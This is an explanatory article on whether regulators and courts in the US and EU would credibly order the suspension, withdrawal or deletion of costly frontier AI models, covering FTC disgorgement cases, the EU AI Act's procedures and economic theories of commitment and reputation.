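# Rising training costs and the credibility of orders to destroy or withdraw frontier AI models

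## Orders to suspend, withdraw, recall or delete an AI model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers build these models by training them, which means running software that processes a huge amount of text and other data and repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, to reduce the model's errors. The weights are what the developer has paid for. Wilf-Townsend (2025) explains in *The Deletion Remedy* that anyone who obtains them can largely reproduce the model's abilities without repeating the training. The model also keeps working even if the developer erases all the training data.

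Regulators and courts in the United States and the European Union can in some circumstances order a developer to take a model out of use. The term "destructive remedy" covers all such orders, from a suspension of a few weeks to the destruction of the weights. Frontier models have become very expensive to build, and many people and businesses now depend on them, so it is uncertain whether an authority would go through with such an order against one, and whether developers expect it to. The money a developer has already spent on training is a sunk cost, which no later decision can recover. It is separate from the loss that people would suffer if the model disappeared, which may be far larger or far smaller.

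### The four kinds of order

| Order | What goes | Can the authority undo it? | If copies of the weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension: the developer stops giving access for a time | Service and revenue while the order lasts | Yes, the developer switches access back on | Other people go on running their copies |
| Withdrawal: the developer stops supplying the model in a market | Sales and access in that market; supply elsewhere can continue | Yes, the weights are intact | The official source closes, but earlier downloads still work |
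| Recall: the developer takes back or disables copies that customers already hold | The use of installed copies | Largely, though customers must install the model again | It works only on copies the developer can trace or switch off |
| Deletion: the developer destroys the weights | The model itself | No | The developer loses its copy and everyone else keeps theirs |

For most frontier models, withdrawal and recall differ little. Customers send requests to the developer's servers and never hold the weights, so cutting off access to those servers achieves both. The distinction matters when a developer has installed a model on a customer's own machines or licensed the weights to a cloud company.

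Deletion differs from the other orders because a developer cannot simply make the same model again. Lawyers also call it algorithmic disgorgement or algorithmic destruction, but LaLonde, in *Explaining model disgorgement*, distinguishes the two. Strictly speaking, disgorgement would remove the offending data and its effects and leave the rest of the model intact, while destruction means starting from scratch. LaLonde compares disgorgement to getting the butter back out of a baked cake, and concludes that an order for disgorgement can amount to an order for destruction, because the developer may have no way to remove only the data and its effects.

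Engineers have some partial remedies when a model has been trained on bad data. They can retrain the model without that data, but this becomes less practical as models grow, and the new model will behave differently, so products built on the old one may break. They can try "unlearning", a family of techniques that push the measurable influence of certain data close to zero. Or they can train several smaller models on separate slices of the data, so that a problem in one slice affects only one model. A developer has to choose this last method before training starts, so it does not help a company that already has a single finished model when it receives an order.

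Some developers publish their model weights for anyone to download, and no order to the developer can then bring the copies back. A court can make the developer close its download page and make a hosting site within the court's jurisdiction remove the files, but it has no practical way to find everyone who saved them. A leak has the same effect. In March 2023 someone posted the weights of LLaMA, which Meta had meant only for approved researchers, and copies spread through file-sharing networks within days. In either case the developer could delete its model and download it again, so the authority would have to forbid use as well as order deletion. Even then the order would bind only the developer and whoever else the authority could name and reach. Orders to delete a public model can therefore still hurt the company commercially, but they do little about a danger that lies in the model itself.

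### The Federal Trade Commission's deletion orders

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has the longest record of ordering model deletion. Its first target was Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that harvested personal information from Facebook users while telling them it collected nothing that could identify them, then used the information to train algorithms for targeting advertisements. In November 2019 the FTC ordered the firm to destroy the data and everything it had derived "in whole or in part" from them, algorithms and equations included. Cambridge Analytica had filed for bankruptcy in 2018 and did not contest the case, so the order was a ruling by the Commission rather than a consent order, as Wilf-Townsend lists it.

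The next case, in May 2021, involved Everalbum, a start-up with a photo-storage app. It had trained face recognition on its users' photos and misled them about whether they could opt out and whether it erased their photos when they closed their accounts. The firm agreed to delete "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" the material. In March 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to almost the same wording after the FTC charged it with gathering children's data through Kurbo, its weight-loss app for young people. WW was a listed company with more than a billion dollars in yearly sales, but the models affected belonged to a side product.

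Two settlements followed in June 2023. Ring, Amazon's home-camera company, agreed to delete models built from customers' video recordings "unless such deletion is technically infeasible". That exception could matter a good deal if a later developer obtained it. Edmodo, an education platform, also agreed to deletion, and the wording that Wilf-Townsend quotes contains no such exception. The next case, in February 2024, involved Rite Aid, a national pharmacy chain already in bankruptcy, whose face-recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as criminals. It is the closest in the series to a safety case, because the FTC was responding to harm the system did in use as well as to the handling of data. Later in 2024 the agency put similar clauses into orders against X-Mode, which dealt in location data, and Avast, a security-software firm that had sold its users' browsing records. It did the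 same with two more data companies, Mobilewalla and Gravy Analytics, on 13 January 2025.

All of these cases except Cambridge Analytica were settlements, which limits what can be inferred from them. A company that settles has decided that keeping its model isn't worth a legal fight. None of the companies made frontier models, and no court had to rule on whether the FTC may order deletion. Wilf-Townsend found no judgment, statute or agency guideline that defined when the remedy is appropriate. Rebecca Slaughter, then a commissioner, said the authority came from the FTC's general power to order relief "reasonably tailored to the violation of the law", and nobody had challenged her on this.

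The phrase "in whole or in part" would affect a frontier developer much more than Everalbum. Wilf-Townsend calls it a "no bad bytes" rule because one unlawful fraction of the dataset subjects the entire model to deletion, regardless of how much that fraction contributed, which is why he objects that the remedy can be grossly disproportionate. A face-recognition model trained on one app's photos is entirely tainted, but the phrase could also cover a model trained on a large share of the public internet because of a tiny fraction of its data.

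The FTC has also passed up chances to use the remedy, including in cases against some of the largest firms. In 2019 it fined Google for harvesting children's data on YouTube but left the recommendation algorithm alone. Commissioner Rohit Chopra dissented, objecting that the fine would not reverse the algorithm's gain from ill-gotten data. The FTC took the same course that year with Facebook's face recognition. Deletion was hardly an established remedy then, so those two cases prove little, but a later case against Amazon is more telling. In 2023 the FTC charged Amazon with keeping children's voice recordings from its Alexa assistant and using them to improve speech recognition. By then it had four years of precedent, and in the same season it required deletion from Ring, an Amazon subsidiary. Yet the Alexa order left existing models in place and only barred Amazon from using the recordings,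 once deleted, to build or improve models in future. The order is consistent with at least two explanations. The agency may have been reluctant to disrupt a product in millions of homes, or it may have judged deletion excessive because the children's recordings were a small part of what had trained Alexa.

The FTC is not known to have ordered the deletion of a model since its two orders of January 2025, and its leadership has become less supportive of the remedy. In December 2025 the agency set aside its 2024 settlement with Rytr, a seller of AI writing tools, saying that the facts alleged broke no law and that the order burdened AI innovation, as Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* reported. The Trump administration had earlier told the agency, in its AI Action Plan, to review all its past orders for such burdens. In March 2026 the FTC settled with the dating site OkCupid,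 which had passed user photos to the AI company Clarifai in 2014. OkCupid promised not to misrepresent its privacy practices, and Duball (2026), in *IAPP Global Summit 2026*, noted that the settlement contained no fine and no corrective measures. On the same day Commissioner Mark Meador described the deletion of data and algorithms as "more extreme measures", and Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, reported that the remedy could fall out of use.

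After the OkCupid case, Clarifai, which the FTC had not accused of anything, certified in April that it had deleted the 3 million photos. It then told a member of Congress that it had also deleted the face-recognition models trained on them, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). Political pressure can evidently lead a company to delete models without an order against it, at least when the models are old and replaceable. The FTC still demands that companies delete data. Its May 2026 settlement with the location-data broker Kochava requires the firm to delete sensitive location records or make them non-sensitive where consumers have not confirmed consent, according to Proskauer's *FTC Remains on the Location Data Beat* (2026). In June it ordered an education technology company to delete unnecessary data after a breach that exposed data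 on more than 10 million students, according to Mealey's *FTC Orders Education Tech Company To Strengthen Security After Student Data Breach* (2026).

### Other legal bases in the United States

Deletion orders appeal to the FTC partly because the agency has lost one way of recovering money. Section 13(b) of the FTC Act lets it ask a federal court for an injunction, and for decades it also used that section to recover consumers' losses. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the section authorises injunctions but not monetary relief. According to Privacy Security Academy's *FTC Privacy Enforcement in 2026 and Beyond* (2026), the FTC under President Biden then signalled that it would rely more on other penalties, including algorithmic disgorgement. The Cambridge Analytica order came before the ruling, so *AMG* can explain why the agency later had more use for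 the remedy, but not where it came from.

Private parties can also seek the destruction of a model under copyright law. Under section 503(b) of the Copyright Act, a court "may order the destruction or other reasonable disposition" of infringing copies and of the articles used to reproduce them. Congress had printing plates and master tapes in mind. The *New York Times*, in its suit against OpenAI, argues that the provision also covers language models, and has asked for the destruction of all GPT and other models that incorporate its articles. By February 2024, four of the sixteen copyright complaints then pending against makers of generative AI explicitly made such a request.

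The argument depends on whether copies can be made from a model, and there is evidence that they can. Google researchers extracted more than 10,000 memorised passages of training data, word for word, from ChatGPT. A developer would reply that such passages are a tiny part of what the model holds and that the developer can filter them out of the model's answers.

Even a plaintiff who wins on infringement has no right to destruction, because the statute leaves the choice to the judge. For permanent injunctions American courts apply a four-factor test from *eBay v. MercExchange*, a patent case that the Supreme Court decided in 2006. The plaintiff must show:

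1. that it has suffered an irreparable injury;
2. that damages would not make up for it;
3. that the balance of hardships between the two sides favours an injunction;
4. that an injunction would not harm the public interest.

A judge would probably weigh similar factors before ordering the destruction of a model. The model's size and popularity would matter under the third and fourth factors. Future losses to the developer and its users plainly count as hardship. The money already spent on training is a weaker basis for claiming hardship, although a developer's lawyers would surely emphasize it.

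State governments have also sought deletion, as Texas did when it sued Meta under the state's biometric data law. But the two state laws that specifically address frontier developers rely on financial penalties and do not list model deletion among their sanctions. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed that December, caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These per-violation penalties are small compared with the cost of training a frontier model, which estimates cited by Wilf-Townsend put at $78 million for GPT-4 and $191 million for Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models.

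### The procedure under the EU AI Act

The European Union has gone further and put the power to remove a general-purpose model into statute. Its AI Act gives this power to the European Commission, the EU's executive, which acts through its AI Office. The power took effect on 2 August 2026. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply (Wilson Sonsini, 2026), so for now the power is hardest to use against the oldest models.

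The AI Office talks to the developer before taking any formal step. The European Commission, in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, called these "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice and reserved its formal powers for cases where they are not enough. Those powers then escalate roughly in order of severity.

Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, in the Commission's consolidated edition, the Commission can request the developer's technical documentation and any other information it needs to judge compliance. It must state the legal basis and purpose of the request and set a deadline.

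Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model, itself or through independent experts, if the documents are insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale danger specific to the most capable models. Under Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, the procedural rulebook of July 2026, the Commission can ask for the weights and for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging so that the developer cannot watch the tests.

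**Dialogue and commitments.** The AI Office can choose to open a "structured dialogue" before it requests any measure. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce the risk during that dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) likens this to EU competition law, where companies often settle by promising to change their conduct without any finding that they broke the rules. The Commission can reopen the case if the developer breaks its commitments or the measures prove ineffective.

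Article 93 lets the Commission request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". Wilson Sonsini and Christoph both describe removal as a step for serious or extreme cases, but the text is looser. The Commission can request risk reduction only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", while Article 93 sets no condition for removal beyond the general one that the measure be "necessary and appropriate".

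A developer that declines a "request" under Article 93 can be fined. Article 101 lists intentional or negligent failure to comply with a measure under Article 93 as a separate ground for a fine, and Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*, which reproduces the Act's preamble, confirms this. The maximum is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The official text applies the same 3 percent to every ground, although Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1 percent for withholding information or access.

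In urgent cases, Article 5(3) of the July rulebook lets the Commission order interim measures, including a ban on making a model available, before it opens proceedings for a fine. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, but the Commission needs only a prima facie finding of infringement. Such a ban comes closest to what the table above calls a suspension, although the rule sets no maximum length. Article 101 does not mention interim measures, so a developer that defied one would presumably face a fine for the underlying infringement.

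It is uncertain what withdrawal and recall would require of a model's developer, because Article 3 defines both words only for an "AI system", the finished product that people use, such as a chatbot. Recall of a system means getting it returned, taking it out of service or disabling it. Withdrawal means keeping a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. The amendments of July 2026 did not extend either definition to models. "Making available on the market", by contrast, expressly covers general-purpose models, so an order to restrict supply has the firmest legal basis. The Commission would no doubt apply the other two definitions to models by analogy, but a developer could contest that reading, for instance over whether it must disable weights that a customer in Germany runs on its own servers. On any reading, the EU order would cover supply in the EU market only, so the developer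 could go on selling the model in America. Nothing in Article 93 provides for destroying weights.

A developer can resist an order in several ways. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* shows that model providers have the procedural rights in the EU's general law on product checks, which include being given reasons for the measure and, unless the matter is urgent, a hearing. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The EU's Court of Justice can review every decision, and can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. Christoph adds that the AI Office has too few staff for the work, and cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

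Whether the maximum fine is enough to make a developer obey a withdrawal order depends on how much profit it makes in the EU. As a rough example, suppose a developer earns a fifth of its turnover there and keeps 30 percent of that as profit. Withdrawal would cost it 6 percent of worldwide turnover in a year, twice the maximum fine, so a developer that considered only the money would refuse and pay. It would comply if its margins or its European business were small enough. Daily penalties for continued refusal would also change the calculation, but Article 101 is unclear on whether the Commission can impose them. It refers to periodic penalty payments when it explains how to set the amount, but the paragraph that grants the power provides only for fines.

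## The view that rising costs make the threat empty

An authority that can legally remove a model may still choose not to. On one view, some frontier models become "too big to delete", so valuable or so widely used that no authority would take them away. A threat is credible only if others expect whoever makes it to want to carry it out when the time comes. If developers expect the authority to back down, the threat won't make them careful. The case for this view draws on two ideas from economics that are much older than frontier AI.

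### Time inconsistency and the soft budget constraint

A policy is time-inconsistent when it is worth announcing in advance but no longer worth carrying out when the time comes. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, illustrated the problem with houses on a flood plain. Suppose it would be best if nobody built there, because flood defences are expensive, and the government announces that it will not provide any. If people believed the announcement, they would live elsewhere. But they can see that dams and levees will be worth the money once the houses are standing, so they build there anyway, and the government then builds the levees.

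The problem in this example comes from the order of events, not from foolishness or corruption in the government. People act on their expectations first, and by the time the government decides, it can no longer influence what they did. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), the background paper to their Nobel prize, the problem arises even when the government wants exactly what its citizens want and nothing unforeseen happens.

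A two-period version shows what the government leaves out. People make a choice x₁ in the first period, which depends partly on the policy π₂ that they expect in the second, and then make another choice, x₂. S measures how well society does overall. When the second period arrives, x₁ is fixed, so the government considers only what π₂ will do from then on. The policy that would have been best from the start also takes account of this term:

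∂x₁/∂π₂ × (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ × ∂x₂/∂x₁)

The missing term is the effect of the expected policy on people's first choice, multiplied by the effect of that choice on society. For a frontier model, x₁ would be the care a developer takes before release, π₂ would be whether the regulator removes a model that turns out to be dangerous, and the missing term would be deterrence. By the time the regulator is dealing with a dangerous model, the developer has already been careful or careless, and removal cannot change that.

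Kydland and Prescott also give an example in which governments resist the temptation. Once somebody has invented a new product, the efficient policy is to refuse a patent and let everyone copy it. Hardly anyone recommends this, because it would discourage invention, and countries have general patent laws instead. So a government can sometimes commit itself in advance to resist the temptation that time inconsistency describes. *Technology Speed Limits (2026)*, a theoretical paper on regulating new technologies, identifies a rule, called an "adaptive speed limit", that a regulator would want to follow at every stage. But that rule limits how far a developer may go next, and a regulator can keep to such a limit more easily than it can remove something people already use.

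The soft budget constraint is a related problem, in which organisations that lose money expect to be rescued. The Hungarian economist János Kornai developed the idea to explain state-owned firms in socialist economies. Marginal Revolution's *Janos Kornai and the soft budget constraint* (2021) reproduces a summary by the economist Gérard Roland, who says that loss-making firms never shut down, so they demanded ever more inputs and barely responded to prices, which led to general shortages.

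Maskin (1996) wanted to explain this without relying on ideology, such as socialist governments' wish to protect jobs. *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) had offered an explanation in which the lender cannot tell good projects from bad ones in advance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bad project costs $100 million to start and another $100 million to finish, then returns $150 million. It loses $50 million overall, so a lender who knew this would refuse to fund it. But once the first $100 million is spent, another $100 million brings back $150 million, so the lender pays. Entrepreneurs foresee this and start bad projects. Dewatripont and Maskin found that spreading credit among many lenders can help, because it lets them commit to not paying the second time.

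The lender in this example rightly ignores the money it has already spent. It continues because the remaining bill looks small beside the return, not out of regret. The developer of a frontier model is in a similar position once it has paid for the training. Keeping the model in service costs far less than building another, so it can look like a bargain even if nobody should have built the model. The choice is even easier for a regulator, which can spare the model by doing nothing.

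### The regulator's decision

Suppose a regulator finds that a frontier model breaks the law and has the power to remove it from the market. The regulator considers only future effects. It removes the model if the harm this would prevent is greater than the loss it would cause to users and others, such as businesses with products built on the model.

| Harm that removal would prevent | Loss that removal would cause | What training cost | Decision |
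|---|---|---|---|
| $3 billion | $1 billion | $100 million | Remove the model |
| $3 billion | $1 billion | $10 billion | Remove the model |
| $3 billion | $8 billion | $100 million | Spare the model |
| $3 billion | $8 billion | $10 billion | Spare the model |

The training cost is not on either side of the comparison, so raising it a hundredfold would not change the decision. Raising the loss from $1 billion to $8 billion would reverse it. If frontier models are becoming too big to delete, rising training costs cannot be the direct reason.

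The same figures also show why the regulator would like to make the threat. Suppose the developer could have prevented the whole $3 billion of harm by spending $500 million on safeguards before release, and would have done so if it had believed the regulator would remove an unsafe model. The cost to society would then have been $500 million. If the developer skips the safeguards and the loss from removal has reached $8 billion, the regulator's best remaining choice is to accept the $3 billion of harm. It would have done better to commit in advance to removing an unsafe model, but it has no reason to carry out the threat now unless it also wants to deter the next developer from skipping safeguards.

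A loss on that scale is conceivable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026 (2026)* says that a small number of models underpin applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields. *Underwriting the Agent Economy (2026)*, a paper on insuring AI, says that three developers (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) have 80 percent of the market. It describes the abrupt withdrawal of a widely used model as an event that could change the risks of many businesses at once. But it also says that most application developers keep backups ready with other providers. If those backups work, customers lose only the difference between their model and the next best one, which may be small.

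Growth alone doesn't make a model safe from removal, because harm can grow with use as well. If the model with a $1 billion loss grows to eight times as many users, the loss may rise to $8 billion while the harm rises from $3 billion to $24 billion, and the regulator would still remove it. The view holds only if the loss grows faster than the harm. That could happen if customers arrange their work around one model and find it hard to leave. It could also happen if the breach is in the past, such as the unlawful collection of training data, and its harm barely depends on how many people use the model today.

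### How a high training cost could still matter

Training cost could affect the decision indirectly, for instance as evidence of the model's value. A regulator will often have only a rough idea of what users would lose, so it may reason that a developer would spend $10 billion on a model only if it expected customers to pay more than that. No regulator or court is known to have reasoned this way about a frontier model. The inference is also shaky, because the spending reflects what the developer hoped for before training, and some expensive models disappoint. Current use and how easily customers can switch would be much better evidence.

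Replacement is a better argument, because the cost of replacing a model is still to come. A developer that has to train a substitute must find the money and computing power again, and users have to wait. Michael Kearns, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Penn Today that retraining from scratch was "clearly infeasible" for networks of this size, given the time and computing resources it takes. In the invented example, if users lose $1 billion for every month without an equally good model, an eight-month wait for a replacement accounts for the entire $8 billion. The argument is weaker if a competitor already sells something as good or if the developer has a successor nearly ready.

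In court, the cost of retraining can count as hardship to the defendant. Wilf-Townsend compares model deletion to cases about buildings that stray onto a neighbour's land. Courts usually let such a building stand and award the neighbour damages if the intrusion is small, removal would be expensive and the builder did not know about it. He sees a parallel where a small and not very valuable part of the training data was unlawful, the developer had no reason to suspect this, retraining would be extremely expensive and keeping the model would do the plaintiff little harm. This argument would do much less to protect a developer that knowingly broke the law or whose model remained dangerous, and Wilf-Townsend notes that courts often order the removal of buildings.

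Even a plaintiff who wins a deletion order may never enforce it. If the model is worth more to the developer than its destruction is worth to the plaintiff, the developer can pay the plaintiff not to enforce the order. Wilf-Townsend thinks this is reasonable when most of the model's value comes from the violation, although he worries that plaintiffs with small claims could extort large settlements. The threat of deletion in a private copyright suit could therefore greatly frighten a developer and still end in a payment. A public agency can't easily make such a bargain, because it would in effect be selling permission to keep profiting from a breach. Wilf-Townsend therefore advises public enforcers to take extra care not to destroy something valuable, which gives an agency another reason to hesitate over an expensive model.

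A model's financing can matter even though its training cost is sunk, because any money borrowed for training is still owed. If an order cut off the revenue meant to repay the loans, lenders would lose money and investors' shares would fall. Governments may also have a stake through contracts or infrastructure agreements. Leicht argues in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* that OpenAI's deals with companies and foreign governments give each partner a reason to lobby for its survival. Competitors would gain part of what these groups lost, since customers would switch to them, but a regulator under political pressure may still give the full loss a lot of weight.

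### Why developers would gain by growing fast

If the view is right, a developer that expects trouble with a regulator should try to make removing its model disruptive before the regulator is ready to act. It could release early, offer low prices, and build the model into the software that hospitals, banks and government offices use every day. Long contracts and features that no competitor supports would make it harder for customers to leave. Spending more on training would help only to the extent that people came to depend on the resulting model. How much this reasoning affects developers' decisions before release is a separate question.

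Companies in other industries have followed a similar plan. *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Pollman and Barry, 2017) describes companies such as Uber and Airbnb that made changing the law part of their business. These companies operated in legal grey areas, grew "too big to ban" and mobilised their users for political support. The paper argues that this strategy suits well-funded, scalable and highly connected businesses, and frontier developers fit that description. But companies like Uber and Airbnb wanted to legalise an entire line of business. A developer facing an order against one model has less leverage if its users can quickly switch to another chatbot.

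### Who has made the argument

Few named people have argued that regulators would refuse to delete an expensive frontier model. The closest statement comes from Dalvin Chien and Malcolm Liu, lawyers at Mills Oakley in Sydney, whose views appear in *In the sidelines of the AI conversation* (de Leon, 2025). They say that a model becomes harder to destroy and rebuild as its developer puts more money and time into it. They conclude that developers should keep unlawful data out in the first place, and they don't predict that regulators will back down. Fortune (2023) drew almost the opposite lesson from the same fact. It noted that GPT-4 had reportedly cost more than $100 million to train, and gave this as the reason developers found the FTC's deletion power "scary". Both views can be true, because a large possible loss frightens a developer only if it thinks the order might come.

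A much bigger debate is about whether AI companies are too big to fail, meaning that a government would rescue them from bankruptcy. *We may face another 'too big to fail' scenario* (2024), an opinion piece in West Hawaii Today, argued that the leading laboratories are, citing their importance to large companies and national security.

The debate intensified on 5 November 2025, when OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested a federal "backstop" for the company's data centre spending. According to ITPro, she said a government guarantee could lower financing costs and let the company borrow more against its own capital. Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree* reported that she wrote that evening that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that the word had "muddied the point". The next day, chief executive Sam Altman said the company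 neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout for AI, according to Tom's Hardware (2025).

Senator Elizabeth Warren was not reassured, and pointed out in a letter of 18 November (Senate Banking Committee, 2025) that OpenAI had asked the administration for tax credits, and for loan guarantees or grants under the Defense Production Act. She suggested that the company might be deliberately entangling itself with the government and the wider economy so that the government would have "no choice but to step in". Leicht thinks the requests were sensible proposals that critics mistook for bailout plans. But he too thinks OpenAI benefits from seeming too big to fail, because the impression reassures investors and makes it harder for politicians to withdraw their support.

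Others rejected the comparison with banks. Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won’t need a government bailout*, wrote that nothing in the technology industry is too big to fail and that failure is characteristic of Silicon Valley. The Harvard economist Jason Furman said that AI companies are "not banks", according to TechStory. Axios' *OpenAI isn't too big to fail. It's bigger* (2025) stressed instead how many companies and investors OpenAI would put at risk if it got into trouble.

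Leicht gives more detailed reasons to doubt a rescue. Governments have rescued large companies to protect jobs, as with the carmakers in 2008 and 2009, or for their strategic value, as with Lockheed in 1971. OpenAI employs comparatively few people, and a crash would cast doubt on the strategic promise of AI. Other companies could take over OpenAI's data centres and staff, and bailing out an unpopular industry would be politically damaging. The point about data centres and staff applies less well to deleting a model, because deletion destroys the one asset that no other company could take over.

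Trout (2025), who works for an AI insurance company, argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that governments cannot credibly promise not to bail out a critical industry after a disaster, and that officials of both American parties increasingly see frontier AI as critical. An industry that expects a bailout will take less care. But he adds that a serious accident could bring a regulatory backlash instead, and that anyone who thinks a backlash more likely should think a bailout less likely. A regulator might have to decide whether to remove a model just after it has caused such an accident, when the public is demanding action against it.

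A developer with several models can also lose one and stay in business, and a government can let a company's shareholders lose everything while its models go on running. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes something like the second case, arguing that if investors give up on the two companies, the United States should turn them into public agencies that provide AI as a public good. The government would then have let both companies fail, but it would be running their models itself and would have more reason than before to keep them in service.

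## The view that the threat remains real

An authority that considers only the future effects of its order may still have good reason to remove an expensive frontier model. If the model's users have a close substitute, they lose little, however much the model cost to train. An authority that expects to deal with many developers can also gain from acting against one of them. It also gives up much less with a temporary order than with an order to destroy the weights.

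### Sunk costs and substitutes

The regulator's comparison does not include training cost, so the important figure is how much more the model is worth to its users than their next best alternative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is worth $10 billion a year to its users and a competitor's model would be worth $9 billion to them. Withdrawing the first model costs them $1 billion a year, plus the trouble of switching. If the competitor catches up within six months, the total is about $500 million plus switching costs. The developer loses nearly all its revenue from the model. Competition can therefore make withdrawal cheap for the public and very expensive for the developer, which is the best combination for a regulator that wants developers to take its threat seriously.

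Competition may also be why the model cost so much. If several companies each spend billions to get slightly ahead of the others, training costs rise, but the public still loses little if any one model is removed.

The argument is much weaker when competing models share the same fault. If every leading developer trained on the same kind of unlawful data, or if all their models can help someone build a weapon, moving users from one to another prevents little harm. Removing all the models would prevent more harm but leave users without substitutes. Competitors also need enough spare computing power to take on the extra users. The regulator's position is strongest when one model is clearly more dangerous than others of similar ability.

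Sunk costs may also sway officials. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985), the psychologists Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer asked people to imagine running a company that could spend $1 million on a plane invisible to radar, although a competitor already sold a better one. About 85 percent would spend the money if the company had already completed 90 percent of the project, compared with about 17 percent if it had not yet started. A regulator has less reason to make this mistake with a frontier model, because the developer spent the money. But a government that had subsidised the developer's data centres might well be reluctant to waste its own spending.

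### Reputation over many cases

Even when sparing a model is the best choice in a single case, it can be a bad choice for an authority with many cases ahead of it. Game theorists have long studied whether concern for later cases can make a threat credible. The German economist Reinhard Selten posed the problem in *The Chain Store Paradox* (1978), where a chain has a shop in each of 20 towns. In one town after another, a local business decides whether to open a competing shop. If one opens, the chain can start a price war, which hurts both sides, or share the market.

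In the last of the twenty towns, the chain has no later competitors to deter, so it will share the market. Everyone can foresee this, so a price war in the nineteenth town would not deter the twentieth competitor, and the chain has no reason to fight there either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, so the chain never fights, even though common sense suggests fighting the first few competitors to scare off the rest. Selten accepted the logic but said that he would fight anyway in the chain's place, which is why he called it a paradox.

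David Kreps and Robert Wilson offered an answer in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982). They assumed that the competitors cannot rule out facing a chain that always fights. An ordinary chain then gains by imitating that kind, because sharing the market even once would show competitors that it does not always fight.

Kreps and Wilson's solution can be applied to a regulator and ten developers, who decide in turn whether to take precautions. Removing a careless developer's model costs the public $1 billion more than tolerating the breach, while each developer that takes precautions saves the public $2 billion. A developer takes precautions only if it thinks the chance of removal is at least 50 percent. The developers believe the regulator may be strict, meaning it will remove an unlawful model whatever the cost. Under the solution, the chance of strictness needed to deter the next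 developer halves with each additional developer due to decide later.

| Developers still to decide, including the next one | Chance of a strict regulator needed to deter the next one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 3 | 12.5% |
| 4 | 6.25% |
| 10 | about 0.1% |

If the developers think there is a 10 percent chance that the regulator is strict, the first seven take precautions and the eighth takes the risk. If any of the first six were careless, an ordinary regulator would certainly remove that developer's model, paying $1 billion to keep the later developers careful. So the threat is credible for most of the sequence, even though the regulator would rather not carry it out in any single case.

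With only three developers, the same 10 percent would not deter even the first. This is a serious problem for frontier AI, which has few leading developers. Each of them releases new models, so an authority may deal with the same company many times. But a company that expects this can build its own reputation by fighting every order in court. Kreps and Wilson also analysed contests in which both sides try to appear tough. In such a contest, an authority with a small legal budget could easily be the one that gives in.

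An authority's reputation also depends on who runs it. An official who expects to leave in two years would take the criticism for removing a popular model, while a successor would get most of the benefit if developers became more careful. The FTC is an example of how quickly a policy can change. In *Keynote Remarks of Samuel Levine*, Levine (2022), then director of its consumer protection bureau but speaking in a personal capacity, said "we are committed" to requiring the deletion of algorithms derived from unlawful data. Less than four years later, Commissioner Meador called deletion one of the more extreme measures. He said that all options remained available but that a remedy "needs to actually solve the problem". Hughes and Whitford noted that the agency had settled a children's privacy case with Disney for $10 million without requiring deletion. A developer that expects such a change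 can try to delay its case until the new leadership arrives.

Orders against small companies may not make the threat credible to large ones either. Chopra (2019), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*, objected to the YouTube settlement partly because the FTC's results "often differ according to company size". He pointed out that a few months earlier the government had named several executives of a small company as defendants in a children's privacy case, whereas Google's executives avoided scrutiny. If Google's lawyers noticed the same pattern, they would have learned little from the later orders against Everalbum and Edmodo about how the agency would treat Google.

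Some evidence suggests that action against one company can change the behaviour of others. *Statement of Joseph J. Simons & Christine S. Wilson* (2019) defended the YouTube settlement, which both had voted for as commissioners, and attached a letter from Yoti, which sells age checks. Yoti wrote that since the FTC's case against TikTok that February, it had signed up three social media and streaming platforms with 105 million users between them. It had also heard people in the industry mention TikTok "as a cautionary tale". Yoti had an obvious interest in crediting the FTC, since fear of enforcement brings it customers. The TikTok case also came before the FTC had ever ordered a company to delete a model, so if it did frighten other companies, a milder remedy was enough.

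### Blame, competitors and security agencies

Officials may remove a model to protect their careers, even when its expected benefits exceed its expected harm. The political scientist R. Kent Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that politicians care more about avoiding blame than about winning credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. If a regulator investigates a frontier model and leaves it in service, and someone then uses it to cause a disaster, the victims will be identifiable and the regulator's decision will be on record. If the regulator removes the model instead, nobody can identify the medicine or software that someone would have developed with it.

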